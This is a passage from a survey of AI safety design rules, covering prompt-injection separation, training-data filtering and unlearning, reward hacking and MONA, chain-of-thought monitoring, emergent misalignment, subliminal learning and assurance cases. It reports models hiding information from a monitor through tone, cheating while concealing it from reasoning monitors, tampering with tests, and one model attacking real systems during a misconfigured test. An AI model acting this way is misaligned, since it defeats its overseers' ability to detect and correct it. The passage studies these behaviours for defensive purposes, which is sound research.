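Someone also has to decide which data to trust and which actions to permit. A general rule such as "never send private documents to outsiders" will block some legitimate work, while writing a separate policy for each task takes effort that users may not want to spend. Progent uses a language model to write the rules, which saves effort but gives attackers another model to mislead.

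Mistakes in the labels undermine every later check. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed version of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. Most systems also trust whatever the user types, so text that a user pastes from a malicious web page carries the user's authority.

A system can ask the user whenever the policy doesn't settle a case, but people who see many such requests tend to approve them without reading them. Clear instructions given in advance may work better. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested agents on 100 email threads that each contained one authorised request and one unauthorised request to write to an outsider. No attacker was involved. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of the threads, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that all external messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to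 zero for the other two. Software outside the model could also enforce a rule that clear every time.

#### Permitted actions with the wrong content

Separation controls which actions an agent takes, but an attacker may still be able to do harm through a permitted action. If Alice asks for a summary of an invoice, the quarantined model has to read the invoice and the system has to show her the result. Text hidden in the invoice could make the summary give the wrong bank account, and Alice could then send the payment there herself. CaMeL's stated goals explicitly exclude preventing this kind of harm, because the system has only displayed a summary, as Alice asked.

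## Keeping hazards out through training data and rewards

Removing an agent's tools leaves its model's knowledge and tendencies unchanged. Developers can influence both during training, because they choose the text the model learns from and the behaviour they reward. If a model can only get a dangerous ability from certain documents, or a bad habit from a certain kind of reward, developers can leave out those documents or that reward.

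Keeping hazards out during training matters most for *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the numbers that training produced. Anyone who downloads a model can turn off a filter on its outputs or train it further, and the developer can't recall the copies.

### Filtering the training data

*Pretraining* is the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns from a huge collection of text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing documents before this stage could keep a model from learning about biological weapons. They measured what the model had learned with a public set of questions on related but fairly harmless biology.

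The filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for terms that a language model had collected from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged, so they were kept. A small classifier then selected which of the remaining documents to remove. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the term search had flagged, or 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

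O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered or unfiltered text. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the removed material when they were not given a list of possible answers to compare. Their scores on unrelated knowledge, common sense and reading were not noticeably lower than those of the unfiltered models.

The team then attacked the models by *fine-tuning* them, or training them further on a smaller set of text, in this case papers on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid one of those safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models.

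The protection is less impressive when measured by the cost of reversing it. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that an attacker who already had suitable text could do so for less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle would be obtaining the text, since the benchmark's creators spent over $200,000 on their documents and questions.

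Leaving hazardous data out of training offers little protection if the data are public. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of protein sequences without any viral proteins. Their largest model became worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, while its predictions for other proteins hardly changed. But fine-tuning on the missing sequences, which came from a public database, restored the lost performance for at most about $80.

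An attacker may not need to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions, and the filtered models did well on them when given a scientific abstract containing each answer. The filter had removed the facts but not the ability to use them, so an agent with a search engine might find what its developer left out. In terms of the four tests, knowledge stored in the model isn't on every path to a dangerous answer. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search engine directly, so the model would add less danger in that case.

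They also combined filtering with *circuit breaking*, which trains a model to scramble its internal activations on dangerous subjects. Together, these defences kept the models from using the abstracts, but they failed when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

Filtering seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. Other researchers have removed toxic text from training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to prompt into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a precise scientific fact comes from a small number of documents, while a model needs no particular fact to be abusive or to comply with a harmful request. If so, a developer can filter out the few documents that contain the fact, but has no similar set of documents to remove for the behaviour.

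#### Removing words instead of documents

A dangerous passage may appear in an otherwise harmless document. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from occasional quotations in the English web pages it was trained on. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject.

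The largest model tested had 1.8 billion parameters. After token filtering, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, and the model did as well as an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computation. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging because the models people worry about are far larger.

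Models trained on filtered data might not recognise the questions they ought to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model with tokens removed from its training data refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and hardly ever refused other questions. The model with whole documents removed did much worse, refusing other questions almost as often as medical ones.

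Medicine and biology overlap, and token filtering slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology. Overlap is a bigger problem in computer security, where defenders need to know how attacks work. A filter that removed this knowledge would fail the third test, because the system would no longer be useful for defence. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also raises the question of whether a model could acquire a dangerous ability from harmless text that passes the filter. Nobody knows how often this happens, so even a perfect filter might not prevent the model from acquiring the ability.

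### Removing knowledge afterwards

If a developer discovers the problem after training, retraining on cleaner data may cost hundreds of millions of dollars. *Unlearning* methods instead try to remove the knowledge from the finished model. A common one, RMU, trains the model so that text on the unwanted subject produces meaningless activations, while activations on other subjects stay roughly the same.

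Unlearned knowledge usually comes back after further training. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning recovered more than 88% of it. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a few samples related to the unlearned subject were enough to recover the knowledge fully, although unrelated samples were not. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that models can recover unlearned content even when the new training data are harmless and don't contain it.

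According to *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026), this happens because the model learns to suppress the knowledge without erasing it. Unlearning of this kind leaves the hazard in the model behind a guard, which fine-tuning removes. The usual tests also check for damage mostly on subjects far from the one removed, and *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) warns that this can give developers "a false sense of progress".

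Suppressing knowledge during pretraining may work better. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of them as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. The table shows how much medical text an attacker needed to bring a model with about 1 billion parameters back to the level of an unfiltered one.

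| Method | Tokens needed | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---:|---:|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning (RMU) | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million | 20 |

Unlearning added little to filtering, while suppression made the attack take 20 times as long. This advantage was 3 times at 113 million parameters and grew with model size. But these small models were still easy to retrain, since 2 million tokens is only about 20 novels. Suppression also somewhat damaged the model's knowledge of biology.

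Filters mislabel some documents. To allow for these mistakes, *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes training that directs what a model learns about an unwanted subject into a reserved set of parameters, which the developer can then remove. Documents that the filter failed to label still mostly changed the reserved parameters. The developer therefore only has to find enough of the dangerous documents for the separation to form.

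### Reward hacking and MONA

After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning to teach a model to complete tasks. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designer would not want if she understood it. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), current agents often write programs that output a test's expected answers without solving the problem, or tamper with the test itself.

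Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing a trick and changing the reward so that the trick no longer increases it. This works only for tricks that somebody notices. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule against *multi-step reward hacking* that doesn't depend on noticing the trick. In this kind of hacking, an early action earns no improper reward by itself but sets up a higher reward later.

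Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches an agent to choose each action for the total reward that follows. If $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$ and the task has $T$ steps, training favours actions at step $i$ that increase

$$r_i + r_{i+1} + \dots + r_T$$

An action that corrupts a later evaluation raises this total, so training reinforces it even if nobody, including the agent's developers, understands why it works. MONA stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". It replaces the later rewards with a prediction, so that training favours actions that increase

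$$r_i + a_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the approval of an *overseer*, a person or model that judges how useful the action is likely to be later. The overseer must judge this without seeing what happens. The agent can still learn to make long plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance.

#### A hidden message in a loan application

Farquhar and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated bank, using a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model had to judge loan applications without considering the applicant's nationality. It first rewrote each application to leave nationality out, then accepted or rejected the applicant after reading only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in that text.

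The researchers made up the applications so that cheating would be rewarded. An applicant's cash flow predicted the "correct" decision 70% of the time, while nationality predicted it 100% of the time.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality, yet it almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey the nationality through the tone of its summary. One applicant, a teacher, earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, which meant the model should accept her, the model's summary presented these numbers as a good sign. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, which meant the model should reject her, it described her low disposable income as a concern.

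Suppose a correct decision earns 1 point, and a hidden message in the summary that reveals the nationality can raise the expected reward for the decision from 0.7 to 1. Ordinary training credits the extra 0.3 to the summary, so the model learns to write more summaries like it. Under MONA, the summary's only reward is the monitor's score, which is the same with or without the hidden message, so training doesn't teach the model to include one.

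The results matched this reasoning. The MONA model scored about as well as a model could without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its decisions. This did not depend on the monitor detecting the hidden message. Both methods used the same monitor and rewards, and each gave a similar result in all five training runs.

#### What counts as approval

MONA works only if the approval doesn't depend on later outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer with a fixed copy of the model, which read each summary and made a loan decision. They rewarded the summary when that decision was correct. The hidden messages came back, because the copy also responded to the summary's tone.

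Human overseers can make a less obvious version of the same mistake. If an overseer asked a prediction market how well the loan decision would turn out, some traders might notice the hidden message and bet on a high score. The overseer would then reward the message without knowing it existed.

A developer can check for the first mistake by reading the training code, without inspecting the model. MONA therefore does fairly well on the second test, which is whether people can verify the condition without referring to an internal fault. How well it does on the first test depends on how the class is defined. Every multi-step hack that reinforcement learning teaches needs later rewards to influence earlier actions, but one-step hacks don't. In another of the paper's tasks, a model wrote a set of tests and then a program to pass them. MONA stopped it from writing tests that were too easy, but the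 model could still have written a program that hard-coded the expected answers.

MONA also can't remove a tendency to cheat that a model acquired before reinforcement learning. And an agent can still raise $a_i$ by misleading the overseer about the current step.

#### The cost and later tests

An agent trained this way can't learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably have discouraged that move. In Go this would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning exactly and leave nothing to hack. For tasks with an imperfect reward, the loss may be worth accepting. In the programming task, the MONA model earned less of the measured reward but wrote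 better programs.

Farquhar and colleagues thought better monitoring was enough for the systems of early 2025 and did not recommend MONA for them. In a later post, *MONA three month later*, they noted that chatbot training already resembles MONA, since people usually rate one response at a time.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) independently repeated one of the original experiments, in which an agent in a small grid has to push a box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then collect the reward twice. The replication confirmed that MONA prevents this.

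The original experiment calculated approval from a policy already known to be good, which a real developer wouldn't have. The replication therefore also tested approval from a learned model. In the best run with a learned model, the agent showed no reward hacking, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% when the approval was perfect. This was a small pilot with limited training, so better approval models may produce much higher rates. Still, an agent that rarely finishes its task fails the third test, even if it doesn't reward hack.

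### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers run monitors that can catch signs of misbehaviour in it, such as a plan to fake a test result.

Penalising a model during training for thoughts about faking a result may lead it to stop writing them down and fake the result anyway. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI observed this in 2025. When they penalised a coding agent for reasoning about cheating, it cheated less at first, but with enough training it learned to cheat without mentioning it.

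According to OpenAI's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, OpenAI avoids penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning. In practice, this means keeping the chain of thought away from the automated graders that set the reward. The rule is meant to prevent a class of failure in which training teaches a model to disguise its reasoning. A grader that never sees the reasoning can't reward the model for disguising it, whatever the disguise would hide.

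The rule preserves the evidence developers need to find and explain misbehaviour, but it doesn't stop the misbehaviour itself. In this case, a design rule makes diagnosis easier instead of replacing it.

OpenAI accidentally broke this simple rule by letting graders see the chain of thought in some of the training of models it later released. It fixed the error and found no clear evidence that the models' reasoning had become harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with the analysis. These findings are reassuring about those models, but the exposure was limited, so they are little evidence of what longer exposure would do.

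Hiding the reasoning from graders also may not be enough. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the loan model's penalty, so that it would have been rewarded for mentioning nationality openly, but it still hid the information in its tone. The reward for correct decisions was enough to teach it this code, without a penalty for openness. A reward for good final answers could likewise shape a chain of thought that no grader reads. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reinforcement learning at its current scale does not appear to make monitoring much harder, but that could change as developers use more of it.

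### When harmless data produce harmful behaviour

Data filters and reward rules depend on a developer recognising the examples that would teach a bad habit. Two findings from 2025 show that developers can't always do this.

#### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The examples discussed only code. On a selected set of open questions about other subjects, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. This spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task to unrelated ones is called *emergent misalignment*.

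In a second dataset, the user explained that he needed insecure code for a class on computer security. The assistant's code was the same, but a model trained on it did not become hostile. So the flaws in the code were not enough to make a model hostile. The assistant's deception of the user in the first dataset seems to have mattered.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) offers an explanation for why a model trained to sabotage code can also start giving hostile answers. A model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, and the easiest way for it to learn to sabotage code may be to adopt a generally malicious character. The researchers found an internal feature associated with such characters, and could increase or reduce the hostile answers by changing its strength. Fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples largely restored the model's behaviour.

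Other evidence suggests that the model's earlier training matters. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's activations before the narrow fine-tuning could predict how badly it would answer particular questions afterwards. It also reports that the fine-tuning shifted the activations in similar directions for the training examples and the unrelated questions.

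A filter that removed every hostile statement would have left all 6,000 examples in place. It fails the first test because a model can become hostile without training on hostile text. Banning insecure code would have prevented the hostile behaviour in this case, but it would also have removed the harmless examples from the security class. A better rule would exclude examples that imply bad intentions, but that is much harder to check.

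#### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues (2025) used one language model, the teacher, to produce training data for another, the student. They instructed the teacher to love an animal, such as the owl, and then had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They removed anything from the output that wasn't a number in the right format, and fine-tuned the student on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

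When the teacher was a model with emergent misalignment, students trained on its numbers sometimes gave hostile answers too, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

Cloud and colleagues found that this *subliminal learning* generally required the teacher and student to start from the same model. A theorem they proved helps explain why. If the two models start with the same weights, a small training step that makes the student imitate the teacher's outputs also moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about. The numbers pass on the trait only to a student built in almost the same way, so a person or another kind of model wouldn't find it by reading them.

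The effect may be less general than it first appeared. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small set of additional weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. The paper focuses on open-weight models because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service, which Cloud and colleagues had used for many of their experiments. If the paper is right, a developer might avoid the problem by changing the training method.

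A content filter fails the second test here, because the numbers contain nothing that people can identify as harmful. But developers could restrict where the data comes from by refusing to train a model on the outputs of an untrusted model with the same starting weights. They could check this from their records without understanding how the trait passes between models. The rule would restrict companies, which often use existing models to write training data for their successors. It would also require them to know which models to distrust, and a hidden trait in a teacher model may be as hard to find as any other fault.

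### An AI without goals

The most far-reaching proposal of this kind, made by Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), is to remove an AI system's tendency to pursue any goals. They worry that a very capable agent might deceive people or resist being switched off because this would help it achieve whatever goal training had given it. These failures could arise in many ways, but they all require a system that pursues a goal.

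Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest building a *Scientist AI* with two parts. One would propose theories about the world to explain observations, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Scientists could use it for research, including research on how to build more capable AI safely.

A system that only makes predictions could still influence the world. If training rewarded accurate forecasts, the system might learn to make ones that come true because people believe them, such as a prediction that a bank will fail. Bengio and colleagues propose a training objective that doesn't depend on what happens in the world after the system answers. They would also limit some questions to hypothetical situations in which nobody hears the answer. As in MONA, training would then have no later outcome to reinforce.

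The paper sets out a research programme, not a finished system. In 2025 Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to develop the idea. The second test will be one difficulty. A developer can check that the training objective ignores later events, but that doesn't establish that the trained network has no goals. Betley and colleagues' model produced text about enslaving humans, although its training data never mentioned it.

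Another objection is that users could easily turn a predictor into an agent. Someone could ask it which action would most likely make them rich, carry out that action, report the result and ask again. A short program could do this thousands of times a day. The predictor would have no goal of its own, but together with the program it would act as if it had one.

Bengio and colleagues respond by proposing that the Scientist AI also serve as a guardrail. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes serious harm, and software would block the action if the probability was too high. This could work for a company that runs the model on its own computers and checks every request. If the weights were public, a user who wanted an agent could leave out the check.

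## Showing that a design rule holds in service

A user who strips a safety check out of a program loses its protection, and so does a company that suspends a rule or forgets to apply it. Even short lapses matter. In the earlier example, a rule that cut exposure by 95% reduced accidents from 2 to 0.1 per million hours. If the same rule lapses for 10% of the time, the rate becomes

$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.29$$

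which is nearly three times as high. Anyone who claims that a rule has removed a class of failure therefore has to show four things:

1. The rule addresses the right condition, one that every path to the harm needs.
2. The system follows the rule as built, and not only on paper.
3. The rule stays in force through updates, repairs and exceptions.
4. The same harm isn't now happening by another route.

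Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check that a system met its safety requirements. They trace the system failures behind accidents to the requirements themselves. Before the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, nobody had properly addressed what the flight-control software would do if a single sensor failed.

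That record comes from software whose workings engineers understood. With a learned component, the second item is also hard, because nobody can read a trained network and confirm that it meets its requirements.

### Operating limits

A common rule for a learned component is to use it only in conditions its developers have prepared it for. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a car that may drive itself only on freeways, in daylight and in good weather. The car needs a way to detect when it has left these conditions so that it can refuse to operate.

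Satellite positioning can show whether the car is on a freeway. Fog is harder to detect because that takes a camera and probably a learned model, which makes mistakes. Suppose there is fog in 2% of driving hours and the detector misses 5% of it. The car then drives itself in fog for 0.1% of driving hours. But if the detector misses 40% of the fog in a region where nobody collected training data, the car drives itself in fog for 0.8% of driving hours there. Making the detector more sensitive would reduce these misses but cause more false alarms on clear days.

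The committee recommends that a separate team collect the data for testing such a detector, so that the test doesn't repeat the developers' oversights. Even then, the measured error rate is accurate only if the test data resemble the conditions the car will meet outside its limits.

Detecting unfamiliar objects is harder still. A network learns to represent the differences its training task requires, but a new kind of object may differ from the familiar ones in some other way. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) describes an experiment with a network that had learned to distinguish six kinds of object. When it received images of four other kinds, it represented many of them so similarly to the familiar ones that a detector could not tell them apart. More varied training data makes this less common, but no method is guaranteed to detect everything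 new. The National Academies add that developers can't check before deployment whether the novelties in their tests are typical of those the system will encounter.

The committee concludes that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, partly because training sacrifices accuracy in rare situations to gain it in common ones. It wants developers to divide the operating conditions into scenarios and set stricter accuracy targets where mistakes do more harm. It also wants systems to act cautiously when uncertain. A car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and look again, whatever the reason. This works only if the component's stated confidence is accurate. When it gives a 99% chance that a pedestrian will go to one of several places, pedestrians must do so 99% of the time.

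Developers can avoid some of these problems by choosing limits that people can check without a learned detector. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives the example of a landing aid that finds the runway with a camera and is intended for hard-surface runways in daylight and good visibility. A pilot can check these conditions with a chart, a clock and a look out of the window. A fence around a warehouse robot is a limit that is even simpler to check.

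### What aviation regulators ask for

Regulators have to decide how much evidence of this kind is enough when nobody can inspect the component. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, suggests that they ask an applicant what the system is for, what people must not use it for, how the developer selected and labelled the data, and whether the tests covered abnormal conditions as well as normal ones. It also suggests asking how the operator will notice declining performance, changes in the data or unexpected behaviour in service. EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", because people may trust a system too much or too little.

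EASA's guidance of March 2024 has a section on *safety risk mitigation*, which is meant for the risk that remains when an applicant can't explain a model as fully as its use requires. The 2026 paper applies similar reasoning to the AI tools that aviation companies use in their own work. A tool may not have to go through *qualification*, the formal process of establishing that people can rely on it, if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it must be qualified if people rely on the output without such a check.

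Pilots are less willing to accept opaque components. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the pilots' association ECA considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or trace their decisions, and wants people to be able to examine how a system works after a failure. An independent check can protect passengers by stopping a bad output, but investigators may still have little evidence to explain it.

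EASA's rules are still proposals. The agency published its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, as Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the consultation was to last three months. In June 2026 the agency released further draft guidance, which extends the framework to reinforcement learning and to operations where no human may be present, according to EASA (2026). Comments on the draft closed in August.

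Manufacturers and regulators are writing a joint standard for developing and certifying aircraft equipment that uses machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The committee began work in 2019 and opened a draft for comment in August 2025. That month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the two organisations behind the standard, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. A separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning has a target date of June 2027, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114*.

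### Guards that have to see

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) would put even more weight on independent checks. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, they argue that engineers should build systems that use AI safely instead of trying to make the AI itself safe. Engineers would treat each learned component as an untrusted black box and surround it with *guards*, such as the shield around the water tank. A guard is most useful when an answer is hard to find but easy to check, because the guard can then be simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly.

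It may also need little information. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a few measurements, such as temperature, pressure and flow, are enough to keep a nuclear reactor within safe limits without a detailed model of the core. In 2024 they complained that the corporate and national AI safety frameworks they had examined did not mention such protections. Those frameworks relied on testing and adjusting the model, which Bloomfield and Rushby compared to a fox guarding a henhouse.

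A car on a busy street is harder to guard than a reactor. The car plans its path using a model of the surrounding traffic. A learned perception system builds that model, and Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) acknowledge in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* that its accuracy can't be assured. If the perception system misses a cyclist, a guard that uses the same model will miss the cyclist too.

The guard could have its own perception system, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this may have to be learned too. They want it to be different from the main system and demonstrably more reliable. How much it helps depends on how often the two fail together. Suppose the main system makes a dangerous mistake in one scene out of 1,000, and the guard misses one mistake in 100. If the failures are independent, a mistake gets through in one scene out of 100,000. But scenes that confuse one camera tend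 to confuse another. If the guard misses half of the main system's mistakes, one gets through in every 2,000 scenes. Bloomfield and Rushby note that engineers can't assume independence, and that it is very difficult to measure how much a second system adds.

Giving the guard an easier task is probably more effective. A laser scanner can check whether anything is in the car's path without identifying it. Engineers can test that function separately, and its failures have less in common with those of a camera that has to recognise cyclists. But the car will also brake for a drifting plastic bag, which is a nuisance and may endanger the driver behind.

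Bloomfield and Rushby expect that checking general-purpose language models, whose correct outputs are hard to specify, will usually require more AI. Yet they call aligning opaque models "an intractable problem". Their case for guards would hold even if training made models much better behaved, and the guard would then have fewer chances to miss something.

### A separation that failed

Isolation is a safeguard that doesn't depend on perceiving danger. A model on a computer with no outside connection can't attack other computers over a network, whatever it has learned to do. The attacks by Claude Mythos 5 during Anthropic's misconfigured security test are evidence of how such a rule fails. Isolation would have prevented the attacks on real systems, but it wasn't in force during the test.

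The model had insisted that the systems were simulated, and Anthropic never found a definitive root cause for this biased reasoning. It is therefore risky to rely on a model's own understanding of where it is. A working barrier would have made finding the cause less urgent, because it would have stopped the model whether it was honestly mistaken or looking for an excuse.

Anthropic's extra training against biased reasoning may make similar attacks less likely, but it isn't evidence that the next test environment is closed. The developer has to check the environment itself, using checks that don't depend on what the model believes. Before each run, a program inside the environment can try to contact an outside computer that the developer owns, and the run should not start if the attempt succeeds. During the run, a monitor on separate hardware can record any outgoing connection and shut the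 test down.

A failed attempt to reach one outside address doesn't show that every connection is closed, so an environment with no outside connection is simpler to verify. Some tests need a connection because the model has to download software. That permitted connection is then the remaining exposure, and a capable agent may try it far more often than would happen by accident.

### A safety case without a diagnosis

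A developer can organise such evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to the National Academies, many industries use safety cases to present evidence that their safeguards work in the expected operating environment. The argument may fail if the system runs in a different environment.

Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, want them to include doubts as well as evidence. Anyone can attach a doubt to any step, and the people making the case must either refute it or accept it openly as a remaining risk. The doubts stay on record so that a later reviewer with the same worry can find the answer. The method is meant to counter complacency and the habit of looking only for evidence that supports the conclusion.

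The table sketches a case for a security test like Anthropic's. The top claim would be that the model will not damage computers outside the test environment during the test.

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't damage an outside computer without a connection to it | How computer networks work | Staff might copy the model's files onto another computer |
| The test environment has no such connection | Inspection of the equipment and settings, and failed attempts to connect | The settings in use may differ from those that the inspectors saw |
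| This stays true until the test ends | Records from a monitor outside the environment | An engineer might open a connection to repair something |
| Files that leave the environment do no damage | Review of every file before release | A harmful program may look ordinary |

The table doesn't explain why the model might attack anything, so a developer could write it before starting the test, even for a model that nobody understands. The last row is the weakest because the reviewer has to judge content that the model produced. A stricter rule could let no file leave except a list of test scores.

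The same kind of case could support a decision to continue training a model that uses real software tools. It would cover what the model does during training but could not establish that the finished model is harmless. The developer would therefore need another case, with different evidence, before giving customers access to the model.

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish what a test measured from what people want to conclude from it. For example, a test may show that a program failed to connect, when the useful conclusion is that no connection exists. The assurance case has to include the reason that the conclusion follows from the measurement. Bloomfield and Rushby also ask for separate judgements of how safe the system is and how confident people can be in that assessment. AECL claimed that it had made the Therac-25 safer by five orders of magnitude, but did not say how confident people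 could be in that claim.

Their standard is that reviewers should accept a step only if they cannot think of any new information that would change their judgement. This depends on what the reviewers can imagine, so a careless team would meet it more easily than a careful one. The standard suits a claim that a computer with no connection cannot send messages better than it suits a claim about a trained network, because it is easier to think of a discovery that would change an opinion about the network.

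#### Evidence about rare accidents

Without a safety case built on the shared condition, a developer might try to show directly that accidents are rare. Dietterich gives the example of a self-driving truck with an acceptable risk of one death per 100 million hours. To be 95% confident of meeting that target from experience alone, the operator would need about 300 million hours without a death. A thousand trucks driving day and night would take 34 years to accumulate those hours.

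Simulation can shorten the wait by making dangerous situations more common than they are on the road. The developer then has to correct for the distortion. Let $P(s)$ be the probability of a situation $s$ in normal operation and $Q(s)$ its probability in the simulation. If $F(s_i)$ is 1 when simulated run $i$ ends in failure and 0 when it doesn't, the estimated failure probability over $n$ runs is

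$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(s_i)\,\frac{P(s_i)}{Q(s_i)}$$

When a simulation makes a situation 100 times as common, each failure in that situation counts as one hundredth of a failure. Dietterich describes a test of a runway detector that used a related method. Random sampling found failures in 0.6% of cases, while 57.2% of the method's samples fell in failure regions. The method produced a similar estimate of the detector's failure rate, about 0.58%, and gave the engineers many more failures to study.

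The estimate is only as accurate as $P$. If heavy rain is five times as common on the truck's routes as the developer assumed, the estimate gives the truck's failures in heavy rain a fifth of the weight it should. Checking a rule requires less information. An operator who has promised not to drive in heavy rain can check this by comparing the truck's records with the weather service's, without knowing how the truck would have behaved in the rain.

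### Updates and exceptions

A safety case describes a system at one moment, but developers often replace learned components. Aviation law requires manufacturers to define an approved design in detail and to classify each later change as major or minor. EASA noted in its 2024 guidance that both requirements may need adapting for AI. Adapting them would mean deciding which data count as part of the design and whether retraining is a major or minor change. Retraining is hard to classify because copies of the retinal classifier that differed only in their random starting point performed differently on a new camera.

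How much rechecking a rule needs after an update depends on where the rule acts. The water-tank shield doesn't rely on anything the agent has learned, so the engineers can replace the agent and keep the shield and its proof. The sign check on a monotonic model is valid for only one set of weights, but an auditor can repeat it in moments after retraining. A rule about training data needs the most work, because the developer has to show that the new data doesn't contain anything that was excluded from the old data.

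The safeguards can fail as well. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) use a method from safety engineering to examine what happens if each protective action is missing, wrong, badly timed, out of order, too long or too short. Their example is an app that uses a language model to recommend walking trails. They found that its developers might upgrade the model because the new version seemed better, without checking how it worked with the rest of the app. They also found that their own first design included a dashboard for monitoring the app but did nothing to ensure that anyone would look at it regularly, or keep looking after hundreds of alerts.

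This was a desk exercise on an everyday app, and a language model suggested many of the hazards, so it doesn't show how often such lapses occur. But unread dashboards are a familiar problem, and the six questions take little effort to ask about any rule. For example, asking whether the isolated test could be "too short" brings up the case where the monitor stops before the model does.

Exceptions need an expiry date. If an engineer opens a connection for one repair and nobody closes it, the exception becomes the normal state. If the operator logs how many hours each exception lasts, they can calculate what fraction of the time the rule was in force and use that figure in the sum at the start of this section.

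### The evidence that a working rule removes

A rule that prevents failures also removes the information those failures would have provided. The Therac-20's circuits hid a software error in this way. Eliminating a hazard can hide a fault even more completely. In a storeroom without solvent, a faulty heater may spark for years unnoticed because there is no solvent to ignite.

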